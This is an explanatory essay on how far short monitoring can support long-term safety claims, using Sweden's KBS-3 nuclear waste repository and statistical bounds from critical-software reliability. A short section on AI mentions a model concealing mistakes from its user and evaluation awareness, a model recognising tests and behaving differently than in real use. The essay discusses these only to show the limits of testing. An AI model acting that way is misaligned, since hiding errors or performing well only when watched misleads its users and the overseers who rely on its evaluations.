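# Confirming long-term safety claims from short periods of monitoring

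## Safety claims that outlast the time available to check them

A long-term safety claim is a claim that a system will do no more than a stated amount of harm over a stated period, called the claimed period. The monitoring window is the time during which somebody can observe the system. Engineers can observe earlier bridges or aircraft engines for about as long as the claimed period, but for a few systems, such as deep repositories for nuclear waste, nobody can. Designers claim that a repository will be safe for tens or hundreds of thousands of years, and people will observe it for some decades. Anyone judging the claim has to use what happens in the monitoring window to infer what will happen in the rest of the claimed period. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make a similar inference when they predict from tests and early use how their systems will behave later under untried conditions.

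### The Swedish repository

KBS-3 is the Swedish design for disposing of spent nuclear fuel, the used uranium fuel from power reactors. The Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB) is building a KBS-3 repository at Forsmark, about 170 kilometres north of Stockholm. Three barriers will separate the fuel from the surface. The first is a canister with a copper shell that resists corrosion and a cast-iron insert that bears the mechanical load. The second is a buffer of bentonite around each canister, a clay that swells as it takes up water and then lets dissolved substances through only very slowly. The third is about 500 metres of crystalline rock. Water moves through this rock mainly along fractures, and the fractures that carry water at repository depth in Forsmark are on average more than 100 metres apart, according to SKB's *Long-term safety for the final repository for spent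 nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2011).

SKB gives the barriers a primary task, keeping the fuel inside the canister, and a secondary one, slowing the escape of radioactive substances if a canister leaks. Neither task depends on pumps, a power supply or staff. Nagra's *A deep geological repository requires planning for two types of safety*, an article from the organisation that plans the Swiss repository, contrasts this with a nuclear power plant, where operators must cool the fuel constantly to prevent a meltdown. A sealed repository needs no operators, which is its great advantage, but this also means that nobody has to be there to notice if something goes wrong.

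SKB's *The Spent Fuel Repository* gives the current timetable. SKB broke ground in January 2025 and expects to start placing fuel in the 2030s. Disposal will then continue for around 40 years while miners excavate more tunnels, until about 12,000 tonnes of fuel lie underground in some 6,000 canisters. The tunnels should reach their full length of over 60 kilometres in the 2080s, and SKB will then seal the repository, about sixty years after breaking ground. When the last canister goes in, the first will have been in the rock for only about four decades.

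### The Swedish criterion

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2009) limits the harm that a repository may do after closure. For a representative person in the most exposed group, the annual risk of harmful effects must not exceed one in a million. Harmful effects here means cancer, fatal or not, and hereditary damage, and the risk is the probability of receiving a radiation dose multiplied by the harm that the dose does. The authority takes the harm to be 7.3 per cent per sievert, the sievert being the unit of radiation dose. The risk limit therefore translates into a dose:

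0.000001 per year ÷ 0.073 per sievert ≈ 0.000014 sievert per year

This is 14 microsieverts a year, or around one per cent of what a person in Sweden receives from natural background radiation.

The binding regulations set no end date for the limit. The time periods come from the authority's general advice and are based on how far calculations can be trusted. For the first thousand years after closure, the authority considers that analysts can assess even matters such as climate with high credibility. From then until about 100,000 years, roughly the length of one glacial cycle, it still asks for a quantitative risk analysis. Beyond that, it considers a strict comparison of calculated risk with the limit "not meaningful", but the analysis should continue for as long as it helps to improve the design, up to a million years at most. *Assessment of canister degradation for the encapsulation of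 spent nuclear fuel* (Strömberg, Calota and colleagues, 2023), written by members of the authority's staff, treats the first 100,000 years as the main period in which the numerical limit applies. The 100,000-year mark also matters physically, because by about then the spent fuel is roughly as toxic as the natural uranium ore used to make it.

A claimed period of 100,000 years is more than 1,600 times as long as the sixty years from groundbreaking to sealing.

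### Why the claim rests on a calculation

Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million risk to people living fifty thousand years from now, so SKB has to calculate it. The calculation is called a performance assessment, which SKB calls a safety assessment. It uses models of the barriers, the rock and the water to predict releases over the claimed period.

The analysts start by describing the repository as it is when the canisters and clay go in. They list the processes that could change each barrier, including heat from the fuel, groundwater flow, corrosion and stress in the rock, and work out how the barriers would evolve through an assumed sequence of future climates. They then look for failure modes, which are specific ways the system could stop meeting the claim. Where a canister could fail, they use a chain of transport models to trace the radioactive substances from the dissolving fuel, through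 any remaining clay and along fractures in the rock, into the soil and water from which people might take them up. Because many inputs are uncertain, the analysts run the chain repeatedly with values drawn from probability distributions and average the resulting doses.

SKB's *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022) reports two failure modes that the company could not rule out. In one, groundwater washes away the clay around a canister, and corrosive substances in the water then reach the copper much faster. In the other, an earthquake makes the rock slip along a fracture that crosses a canister's position and shears the canister. In the central version of the corrosion case, the average dose peaks at 0.2 microsieverts a year, about one seventieth of the dose that corresponds to the risk limit.

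That margin, and so the claim that the repository will meet the Swedish limit, depends largely on how long the canisters last. Strömberg and colleagues present a deliberately extreme calculation in which all 6,000 canisters have already failed on the day of closure, so that only clay and rock hold the waste back. They stress that the case is hypothetical. The peak annual dose is around 1,000 microsieverts, which is close to natural background but some seventy times the dose that corresponds to the limit.

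The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority requires a safety analysis before construction, again before operation and again before closure, and each analysis has to cover at least ten thousand years. When the first analysis is due, no canister is in the ground, so only the undisturbed site can be monitored. Later observations can support or correct the analysis, but they cannot replace it.

### What monitoring is for

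Designers intend a geological repository to isolate its radioactive waste for many thousands of years. For this reason, according to the foreword of the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Monitoring of geological repositories for high level radioactive waste* (2001), nobody should expect monitoring of the surroundings to reveal any increase in radioactivity due to the repository, so monitoring serves other purposes.

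The measurement that bears most directly on safety is radioactivity around the site, but it cannot yet show whether the claim is true or the canisters will start to leak after 20,000 years. In either case, the instruments will show no added radioactivity for at least as long as anyone now alive will be reading them.

Operators mostly cannot inspect the canisters directly. In many designs they install the buffer right after the canister, and the IAEA points out that this drastically limits access from then on. Taking a direct reading would mean drilling or running a cable through barriers that are supposed to stay tight. SKB explained in 2011 that it had decided against instruments on the canisters, buffer and tunnel backfill of its finally disposed waste for this reason. As a compromise, the IAEA suggests a heavily instrumented demonstration area in the same rock, in a separate part of the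 repository or nearby, where sensors cannot harm the real barriers. Operators would still have to infer how the 6,000 other canisters are behaving from measurements of similar canisters in similar surroundings.

The IAEA lists five purposes for monitoring a repository: to inform decisions on each step of construction, operation and closure; to test some of the models behind the safety case; to give the public grounds for confidence before it agrees to major steps; to build a long environmental record of the site for later generations; and, if the repository holds fissile material, to guard against its unlawful retrieval. None of these makes the safety of the sealed repository depend on continued monitoring. The IAEA rejects such dependence on ethical and practical grounds, because it would leave a burden to people who did not benefit from the electricity and might be unable to carry it.

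Of these purposes, testing models comes closest to checking the long-term claim. Over several decades, an operator can observe how groundwater responds to excavation, how heat from the fuel spreads, how the clay takes up water, and how clay, cement and other introduced materials react with the rock. The performance assessment includes predictions about these early processes. An operator may also be able to look for precursors, which are measurable changes that come before a failure in its causal chain. In SKB's first failure mode, for example, loss of clay comes before the faster corrosion. What can such observations show about a failure that would occur, if at all, thousands of years after the last reading?

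Whether a short period of monitoring can support a long-term safety claim depends partly on whether later conditions resemble present ones. A regime is a set of conditions under which the same processes dominate a system's behaviour. SKB's 2011 assessment divides the future climate at Forsmark into three such regimes, which it calls climate domains: a temperate one like today's, a periglacial one with permafrost, and a glacial one with an ice sheet over or near the site. SKB considers all three highly likely to occur repeatedly within a million years, but the whole monitoring period falls in the temperate domain.

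### The counterpart in AI

Before an AI developer releases a new model, testers give it prepared tasks and conversations and record what it does. After release, the developer can observe real use, which in the first weeks or months includes requests that no tester thought of. Based on this evidence, people then rely on the model or its successors in a later regime, where the systems are more capable, work longer without supervision, and have access to tools and decisions that the tested model never had. Neither the tests nor the early use sampled that regime. A failure mode here might be a model concealing a mistake from its user, and a precursor might be a milder form of the same conduct in a weaker model.

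Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in use, so a good result may hold only for tests. Copper canisters do not raise this difficulty, because their corrosion does not depend on whether an inspector is present. Measurement can still disturb a repository, which is why SKB keeps cables out of the clay.

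The comparison also has limits in the other direction. AI safety claims are seldom made for a set number of years. They cover a range of uses or capability, and monitoring may end because a new model replaces the old one. Geologists also know a good deal about the conditions ahead for Forsmark, because ice sheets have come and gone in cycles of about 100,000 years for the last 700,000 years. There is no such record for AI systems more capable than any that exist.

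### Time, number of cases and conditions

The gap between the monitoring period and the period a safety claim covers has at least three parts, which call for different evidence, so monitoring for longer is not enough to close it. The conditions in Strömberg and colleagues' paper help to tell these parts apart. They expect no canister to fail during the time over which the regulator applies its numerical limit, provided that only general corrosion (an even thinning of the surface) attacks the copper, the clay buffers stay intact, the sulphide concentrations measured in today's groundwater persist indefinitely, and the assumed flow rates are right even for the most exposed canisters. Sulphide is the dissolved substance that matters most for copper once the oxygen left over from construction has gone.

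The thinning of the copper illustrates the gap of time. The copper thins slowly, and will continue to do so if nothing around the canister changes. Applying a rate measured over twenty years to 100,000 years stretches the measurement five thousandfold, so a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the estimated lifetime. Longer monitoring or a more precise instrument would steadily reduce that error. The nearest equivalent in AI is a fault that builds up during a very long task, which testers would find if they let the task keep running.

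The proviso about the most exposed canisters concerns how many canisters are monitored. Corrosion would be fastest in holes with both unusually sulphide-rich water and a fracture that carries a lot of water, and few of the 6,000 holes will have both. Even in a calculation that assumes high sulphide everywhere and badly eroded clay in every hole, Strömberg and colleagues find that only a handful of canisters fail within a million years. A demonstration area with ten canisters would very probably include none of the most exposed holes, and running it for another century would not change that. The operator needs to monitor more holes or know well how they differ. Similarly, if an AI model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 similar conversations has about a one per cent chance of catching it.

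The remaining questions are whether the clay will stay intact and the groundwater will keep its present chemistry under conditions that differ from those monitored. Swelling clay and groundwater will together press on every canister with about 14 megapascals relatively early, but the designers have to allow for around 50 under a thick ice sheet. The earthquakes that could shear a canister would also occur mostly during future glaciations. Readings from the temperate period include no observations under ice, however long they continue and however many canisters they cover. The chemistry around the copper changes much sooner, from oxygen-bearing to sulphide-bearing water, which complicates even the experiments that SKB has run on copper in clay for decades. In AI, conditions change with each gain in capability or authority, and if a model can tell a test from real use, they have already changed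 on the day of release.

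## What a record without failures proves

If a repository operates for fifty years with no recorded canister failures, that record puts an upper limit on the hazard rate, the chance of failure per unit of time for a canister that has not yet failed. Calculating this limit requires assuming that the hazard rate stays constant, that canisters fail independently, and that someone would notice a failure.

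### The bound from zero failures

With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of no failure in T years is exp(−h × T). The higher the hazard, the less probable a long clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any hazard that would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. Setting exp(−h × T) equal to 0.05 gives h × T ≈ 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound is

h ≤ 3 / T

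The same rule works for counted trials. After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failure per trial is about 3/n, so 10,000 test conversations with an AI model that produce no dangerous answers are still compatible with a rate of about three in 10,000. The 95 per cent describes how often the procedure would give a bound above the true chance of failure if it were repeated. It is not the probability that the true chance lies below this particular bound, which also depends on what one believed before seeing the record.

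For one facility watched for 50 years without a failure, the upper bound on the hazard is 3/50, or 0.06 a year. A facility with that hazard would last about 17 years on average and would be unlikely to reach 50. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is exp(−600), which is effectively zero. But a facility with no hazard would have produced the same record, so 50 years without a failure can't show whether a facility will last 10,000.

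Counting canisters instead of facilities gives a much lower bound on the failure rate. If 6,000 canisters each go 50 years without failing, the record covers 300,000 canister-years, and the bound is 1 in 100,000 per canister-year. At that rate, a canister still has a probability of 1 − exp(−1), or about 63 per cent, of failing within 100,000 years, so the record is consistent with about 3,800 of the 6,000 canisters failing in that time.

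Even this is too favourable to the Swedish case. SKB will place its canisters over about 40 years, so when the last one goes in, the average canister will have been underground for about 20. That makes 120,000 canister-years, and the corresponding bound allows up to 92 per cent of the canisters to fail. Lowering that to 1 per cent would require monitoring all 6,000 canisters for about 5,000 years.

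### Canisters that age

A constant hazard means that a canister 50,000 years old is no more likely to fail next year than a new one. That may be reasonable for random accidents, but corroding copper becomes more likely to fail as it thins. Engineers often describe ageing with a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to age t is exp(−(t/η)^k). The scale η is the age by which 63 per cent of the units have failed, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes with age. The hazard is constant when k = 1 and grows with the square of age when k = 3, so in the latter case a canister twice as old has four times the hazard.

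For 6,000 canisters with no failure in 50 years, the 95 per cent bound requires 6,000 × (50/η)^3 to be at most 3. The record therefore establishes only that the scale η is at least 630 years. Going from 50 to 100,000 years multiplies age by 2,000 and the exponent by 2,000 cubed, or eight billion. If η is 630 years, the chance that a canister survives 100,000 years is exp(−4,000,000).

The table gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of canisters that could fail, given the same 50 years without a failure. The row with shape 0.5 is for a hazard that falls over time, as when a few badly made canisters fail early and the sound ones remain.

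| Assumed hazard | Failed within 1,000 years | Failed within 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falling with age (shape 0.5) | 0.2% | 2% |
| Constant (shape 1) | 1% | 63% |
| Rising with age (shape 3) | 98% | 100% |

Every row uses the same record, so the differences come entirely from the assumed shape. If the hazard rises, longer monitoring lowers the figure very slowly. With shape 3, monitoring would have to last about 37,000 years to bring the last figure down to 1 per cent.

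Corrosion could produce an even sharper rise. The copper shell has a nominal thickness of 50 millimetres, according to Strömberg and colleagues. If it thinned by 0.05 millimetres a year, far faster than they or SKB expect, no shell would be breached for a thousand years, and then all of them would be breached at nearly the same time. After fifty years, measuring the copper would reveal a loss of 2.5 millimetres from each shell, but no canister would have failed.

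### Canisters that fail together

Multiplying canisters by years treats each canister as a separate trial. This breaks down with common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes many units fail. Let h be the hazard from causes that act on one canister at a time, and c the hazard from a shared cause that would breach them all. The chance of 50 clean years is then

exp(−(6,000 × h + c) × 50)

The number of canisters multiplies only h, so the bound on c is 0.06 a year, the same as for one facility. Showing that the chance of a shared failure is at most 1 per cent in 100,000 years would take about 30 million years of monitoring without one.

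The canisters in a KBS-3 repository share a design, a copper alloy and a type of clay, and the same kind of pressure acts on them all, so a mistake about the chemistry would affect every canister. During the Swedish review, independent researchers argued that copper corrodes even in oxygen-free water, and that the canisters' lifetimes would be several orders of magnitude shorter than SKB had calculated. Strömberg and colleagues found no compelling support for such short lifetimes. If the critics were right, though, having 6,000 canisters would offer no protection, because the same error would apply to all of them.

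### Failures that nobody sees

The bound also holds only if monitoring would detect every failure. If it detects a failed canister with probability d, the bound rises from 3/300,000 to 3/(d × 300,000) per canister-year, which is 1 in 1,000 when d is one per cent. If d is zero, the record sets no bound.

For KBS-3, d is probably close to zero, because the canisters will carry no instruments and the clay and rock would hold back a leak. The figure of 1 in 100,000 per canister-year therefore applies to a hypothetical repository where operators can inspect every canister.

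### The same limit in critical software

Software engineers faced this problem when computers took over control of aircraft. The usual requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure.

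Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers with one copy of the system would wait 1.1 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure rate and noted that a changing one would make testing harder, because testers would have to estimate the rate separately for each stage of a mission. Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. In one experimental program, finding the last fault that needed repair would take about 340,000 years, even if the trend continued.

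Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other end and asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect. Start by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After a clean period t₀, the rates that would probably have produced a failure lose most of their weight. Averaging the chance of survival over the rates that remain gives

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

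When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of lasting that long again. By the same formula, a repository that has gone fifty years without failure has an even chance of going another fifty and about a 0.5 per cent chance of going another 10,000.

Developers usually have reasons to trust their work, so hardly anyone starts from such complete ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge this and calculated how much trust is needed. Suppose that testers have seen 1,000 hours without a failure and want to conclude that the system has an even chance of running for a million. Before testing began, they must already have put that chance at 46 per cent in one example and 49.9 per cent in another, so the tests contributed almost nothing to the conclusion.

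Redundancy doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because testing may not reveal how often redundant programs fail together. In a redundant system, separate teams write several versions of a program, and a voting mechanism discards the answer of any version that disagrees with the others. Butler and Finelli considered versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two should fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But if joint failures actually occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal none, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.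 Littlewood and Strigini give one reason for such results, which is that some inputs are hard to handle correctly, so when one team gets an input wrong, other teams are likely to get it wrong too.

Faster computers have since made it practical to run very large numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this eases the problem of test length, but it also makes it more important to know whether the test oracle, the means of deciding if an answer was correct, can be trusted. In automated driving, even deciding what counts as a failure can be hard. If a car brakes and no collision follows, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to tell whether it needed to brake. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*,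 found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from records that count failures without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms, even when they try to use those records cautiously.

### How much an assessor must believe beforehand

An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior probability distribution over all possible failure rates, and few assessors could defend every detail of one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements of prior belief, such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the chance of failure is below 1 in 10,000". The method takes every distribution that fits those statements, updates each on the observed record, and uses the least favourable result, so the conclusion does not rely on beliefs the assessor did not state.

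An assessor who assumes less about the software beforehand needs to see far more failure-free operation to reach the same confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered software that acts only on demand, such as the protection system of a nuclear plant. They asked how many demands it must handle without failure before an assessor can be 99 per cent sure that it will handle the next 46. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands. An assessor who commits only to a few coarse statements taken from that distribution needs between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the statements.

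These figures still assume independent demands, and a small departure from independence can matter a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how, when the prior evidence is weak and test results may be correlated, a cautious assessor may have to become less confident as clean runs accumulate, because a system that is not quite good enough might also produce them.

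Strong long-term claims become possible if the assessor has grounds to believe that the system contains no dangerous fault at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of n flights without a failure as

p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^n

Here p is the probability that the software has no such fault, and q is its chance of failing on each flight if it has one. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but p does not change. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that the software is fault-free can therefore be at least 99 per cent sure that it will complete any number of flights without failing. That confidence has to come from analysis of the design, since no amount of test flying could provide it.

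The same reasoning applies to a repository. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the design is sound, meaning that no canister will fail in 100,000 years, and has no view about the hazard if it is unsound. The least favourable case is a hazard of about 8 in 100,000 a year for the whole repository. Such a repository would almost certainly have a failure within 100,000 years, but would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of one in the first fifty. Fifty years without a failure would therefore raise the assessor's conservative confidence in a failure-free next 100,000 years from 90 per cent to only 90.04 per cent. A failure-free record of 100,000 years would raise it to 97 per cent. A single failure would change the assessor's confidence far more than either record, because it would show that the design is unsound.

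Aircraft makers also start with short records. They may make around a thousand test flights of a type that will go on to make a hundred million flights or more. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certification works because it initially requires confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. SKB could extend its confidence in a similar way while it is placing canisters, if it could detect failures. But closing the repository would mean extrapolating from a few decades of experience to 100,000 years in one step.

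*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how far a self-driving car's safe winter driving supports a claim about summer driving in the same city. In its example, a hypothetical assessor starts out 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor needs to support a weaker claim, that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, conservative confidence in that claim is 84 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 90 per cent, but further winter driving adds little because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how high it can go. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real fleet, but they show that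 a clean record gives only limited support even to a modest claim with favourable assumptions about the change of season.

### Why repository programmes do not count failures

An engineer at SKB might object that none of this affects the actual safety case. SKB relies on its performance assessment, which is based on the physics and chemistry of the barriers and can be made without waiting for canisters to fail. No repository programme bases its safety case on a count of failed canisters.

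The objection is correct, and repositories also have an advantage over software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can often make a structure strong enough for loads well above those it will meet, and infer that it will withstand ordinary ones. This inference works when the structure responds continuously to load and the engineers know which loads matter. It doesn't work for software, because an unremarkable combination of inputs may trigger a fault. A repository's copper and clay behave much more like the engineers' structure, so the pessimistic conclusions about software don't fully apply to them.

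Some software specialists go further and reject failure probabilities for design faults. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article, they think such figures waste resources and encourage self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a calculation is useful if it exposes weak grounds for confidence. They also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can support, since the limit depends on the system and on the other evidence about it.

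For a repository, the calculation shows how much other evidence is needed. For example, a claim that no more than 1 per cent of the canisters will fail in 100,000 years requires an average hazard of at most about 1 in 10 million per canister-year. Fifty years without a failure among all 6,000 canisters would give an upper bound on the hazard 100 times higher than that, assuming constant hazard, independent failures and perfect detection. For a cause that all the canisters share, the bound would be 600,000 times too high. If failures go undetected, the record contributes nothing, and the claim depends entirely on what is known about copper, clay, rock and groundwater.

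Decades of operation without a reported leak are weak evidence of long-term safety, although they may come to sound convincing. Such a record is about as probable if the canisters will leak later as if they will last, so its likelihood ratio is close to one.

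## Which early indicators are diagnostic of later failure

An observation supports a safety claim only in comparison with something else that might be true instead. The likelihood ratio puts a number on that comparison:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if the claim is true) ÷ P(observation if a stated rival is true)

Multiplying the earlier odds of the claim against the rival by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of ten turns even odds into ten to one, while a ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged, however long the observation took. A diagnostic indicator is an observation whose ratio, for a given failure mode, is far from one in either direction. The definition specifies the failure mode because a reading that nearly rules out one way of failing may have no bearing on another.

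### Fifty years of silence

Before a hypothetical repository opens, an assessor gives a probability of 0.90 that containment will hold for the whole claimed period, 0.08 that it will fail at some point after 1,000 years, and 0.02 that it will leak within decades. Instruments around the site then register no release for fifty years. This result is certain if containment will hold for the whole period or fail only after 1,000 years, because in either case nothing escapes in the first fifty years. If the repository leaks within decades, the instruments have a 0.1 chance of missing it.

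P(silence) = 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.982

P(containment holds, given silence) = 0.90 ÷ 0.982 ≈ 0.917

P(late failure, given silence) = 0.08 ÷ 0.982 ≈ 0.081

Fifty years of clean readings raise the probability of containment by less than two percentage points. The whole gain comes from the early leak, whose probability falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Containment and late failure share that lost probability in proportion to their prior probabilities, so late failure becomes very slightly more likely and the odds of containment against it stay at 11.25 to 1. Even instruments that never missed an early leak would raise the probability of containment to only 91.8 per cent.

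An operator can learn more by measuring something other than releases. Suppose that the 0.08 probability of late failure consists of 0.03 for failures that begin with clay that never swells properly and 0.05 for failures that begin only under a future ice sheet. The operator measures the pressure of the clay over the same fifty years. If the clay is sound, the readings match the design with probability 0.95 rather than 1, because instruments sometimes err. If the clay has not swollen properly, they match with probability 0.10. Matching readings therefore have a likelihood ratio of 9.5 against the clay failures. The ratio against the ice failures is exactly one, because the clay is still sound in those cases. The example assumes that the clay is also sound in the case of an early leak.

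| Possibility | Before monitoring | After fifty silent years | If the clay readings also match | If the clay readings do not match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment holds | 90% | 91.7% | 94.2% | 60.3% |
| Late failure from badly swollen clay | 3% | 3.1% | 0.3% | 36.2% |
| Late failure under future ice | 5% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| Early leak | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Readings that match the predictions nearly rule out failures from faulty clay but don't change the probability of failure from ice. Readings that don't match would shift belief much more, as unexpected results do when people already think a claim is probably true. Even then, containment would remain the most probable outcome, because a faulty instrument could plausibly explain the mismatch instead of faulty clay.

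### Four conditions for a useful indicator

A reading has a likelihood ratio of one when it is equally probable under the claim and the competing claim. This can happen in four ways, and a useful indicator has to avoid all of them.

An early indicator of failure has to lie on the causal path to that failure or be a side effect of something on that path. A canister's heat output does not qualify, because it depends only on the isotopes in the spent fuel and follows the same curve whether the copper lasts five thousand years or a million. The MoDeRn Project's *Case Studies* (2013), from a European research project on repository monitoring, gives the position of a canister in its hole as an example of a side effect, since it could indicate how the clay around the canister is behaving.

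An early indicator must also change within the monitoring period. Permafrost and ice sheets are on the causal path to several failure modes, but they will not reach Finland's spent nuclear fuel repository at Olkiluoto for several millennia.

An early indicator is useful only if it would read differently if the safety claim were false. Some quantities change early enough to observe but would change in much the same way in either case. For example, Posiva wants the groundwater at repository depth to contain less than 35 grams of dissolved salts per litre in the long run, but accepts up to 70 while construction is disturbing the site. A reading of 50 during construction would be expected whether or not the salinity later falls below 35.

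The last condition is that the instrument must keep working throughout the wait without harming the barrier. In the invented example, if there is one chance in ten that the pressure sensor has failed and is stuck at the design value, matching readings have probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955 with sound clay and 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 = 0.19 with bad clay. The ratio drops from 9.5 to about 5. With an even chance of a stuck sensor, it is below 2. Thicker cables or more frequent access do not solve the problem if they open a path for water through the clay.

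### Releases, precursors, starting conditions and workmanship

Radioactivity outside the repository means that containment has already failed, so it is too late to be an early indicator. The MoDeRn Project assumes that a KBS-3 repository would be monitored for at most 100 years. It considers it reasonable to assume that no canister would be breached in that time, even if some corroded much faster than expected. Its example monitoring programme therefore excludes processes that start only after a breach.

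A few precursors of failure appear early enough for a short period of monitoring to detect. In SKB's corrosion failure mode, the precursor is loss of the clay around the copper. One cause is what engineers call piping, in which groundwater that flows strongly enough can cut channels through the clay and carry some of it away. Piping can occur only before the clay saturates, so an operator could detect it within decades by finding that the clay has shifted or presses too weakly on its surroundings. Thinning of the copper is a more direct precursor, but it is slow and hidden behind the clay.

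Other readings check the starting conditions used in the performance assessment. At Olkiluoto, the buffer has to reach a swelling pressure of 2 megapascals, and its hydraulic conductivity, a measure of how readily water passes through, must not exceed a trillionth of a metre per second. Posiva expects the buffer to meet both requirements if its density after saturation is between 1,900 and 2,050 kilograms per cubic metre. The clay is installed as blocks and pellets with gaps between them, and it acquires these properties over years or decades as it takes up groundwater, swells and closes the gaps. If it ended up outside these limits, the calculation would be wrong from its first year. The monitoring window covers much of the period in which the outcome becomes visible.

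Checks that the builders followed the design can produce the clearest results. The MoDeRn Project gives a calculated example from a German concept for a repository in rock salt, where a shaft seal with three plugs, one of bentonite and two of different concretes, keeps water out. If the seal is built as designed, water pressure inside the shaft hardly changes for a century, with a small rise at only two of the nine monitoring levels. Significant changes take at least 300 years, and water gets through the whole seal after about 1,700. The project also modelled a badly installed seal, in which all three plugs were more permeable, by factors ranging from about three for the bentonite to 10,000 for one of the concretes. In that case, pressure began to rise within ten years at almost every level. Such a rise would be very improbable in a sound seal, so its likelihood ratio is far below one.

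This is a model result, and it relies on wireless transmitters that can send readings up the shaft to the surface. If the bentonite plug at the top is sound, almost no water reaches the concrete plugs below it within a century, so readings from the lower levels would barely change even if the concrete were defective.

### How the European projects chose what to measure

*Monitoring During the Staged Implementation of Geological Disposal* (MoDeRn Project, 2014) describes the project's procedure for deciding what to monitor. The measurement of swelling clay in a KBS-3 repository illustrates how a parameter is selected.

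The analysts start from each barrier's functions in the safety case, such as the buffer's function of protecting the canister. They then search a catalogue of processes for those that could impair these functions. For the buffer, Posiva's catalogue includes heat transfer, water uptake and swelling, piping, chemical erosion, changes in the clay minerals, and microbial activity. Next, they look for measurable parameters that characterise each process. For water uptake and swelling, these are the moisture in the clay, its swelling pressure and the pressure of the water in its pores.

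The operator considers feasibility only at this stage. Sensors exist for all three parameters, but under the KBS-3 safety case they cannot be placed inside a real buffer. The proposal is to dig a separate tunnel with four holes about ten metres apart, containing heated dummy canisters with the size, weight and materials of the real ones but no fuel. Sensors would surround each dummy at three heights, with four measuring positions at each height. At the end, the operator would dig out the canisters and examine the copper and clay directly. This arrangement keeps water uptake and swelling on the list of parameters to monitor. The operator then discusses the list with regulators, local people and other stakeholders. The final programme also sets trigger values, which are results that commit the operator to further action.

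The MoDeRn Project rejects alteration of the clay minerals as an indicator because it is too slow to detect within any conceivable monitoring period. The process does bear on safety, since bentonite swells because of the mineral montmorillonite, and if enough of it turned into something else, the buffer would stop working as a seal. Posiva argues that the change will remain insignificant if the clay stays below 100 degrees Celsius and the groundwater composition stays within limits. An operator can measure the temperature, so a reading of 80 degrees confirms one premise of the argument, but the rest depends on laboratory work and models.

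Rejecting parameters this way can exclude important processes, so a reader who saw only the final list of parameters might mistake it for a list of what matters most. In a Finnish list of processes that construction at Olkiluoto could set off, twelve have the highest rating for importance to repository performance. The programme leaves out three of the twelve as unfeasible to monitor: changes in the minerals that line the fractures, changes in the rock itself, and the damaged zone that forms around a tunnel as miners excavate it. The first two processes are too slow, while the damaged zone forms almost at once and then stabilises, so there is little left to follow.

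Modern2020, the successor project, tried to make the selection more systematic. CORDIS's *Development and Demonstration of monitoring strategies and technologies for geological disposal*, the European Commission's account of the project, reports that its partners developed screening methods and tried them in test cases for different national programmes. Nagra has since drawn up a method of its own for the Swiss pilot repository, which will hold a small, representative share of the waste. As Blechschmidt, Lanyon and colleagues (2021), in *Pilot Repository Monitoring*, describe it, the method has five steps:

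1. Identify the parameters that matter for safety.
2. Decide whether monitoring them is of interest.
3. Decide whether it is practicable.
4. Look for models and criteria against which to judge the readings.
5. Assess the overall case for monitoring each parameter.

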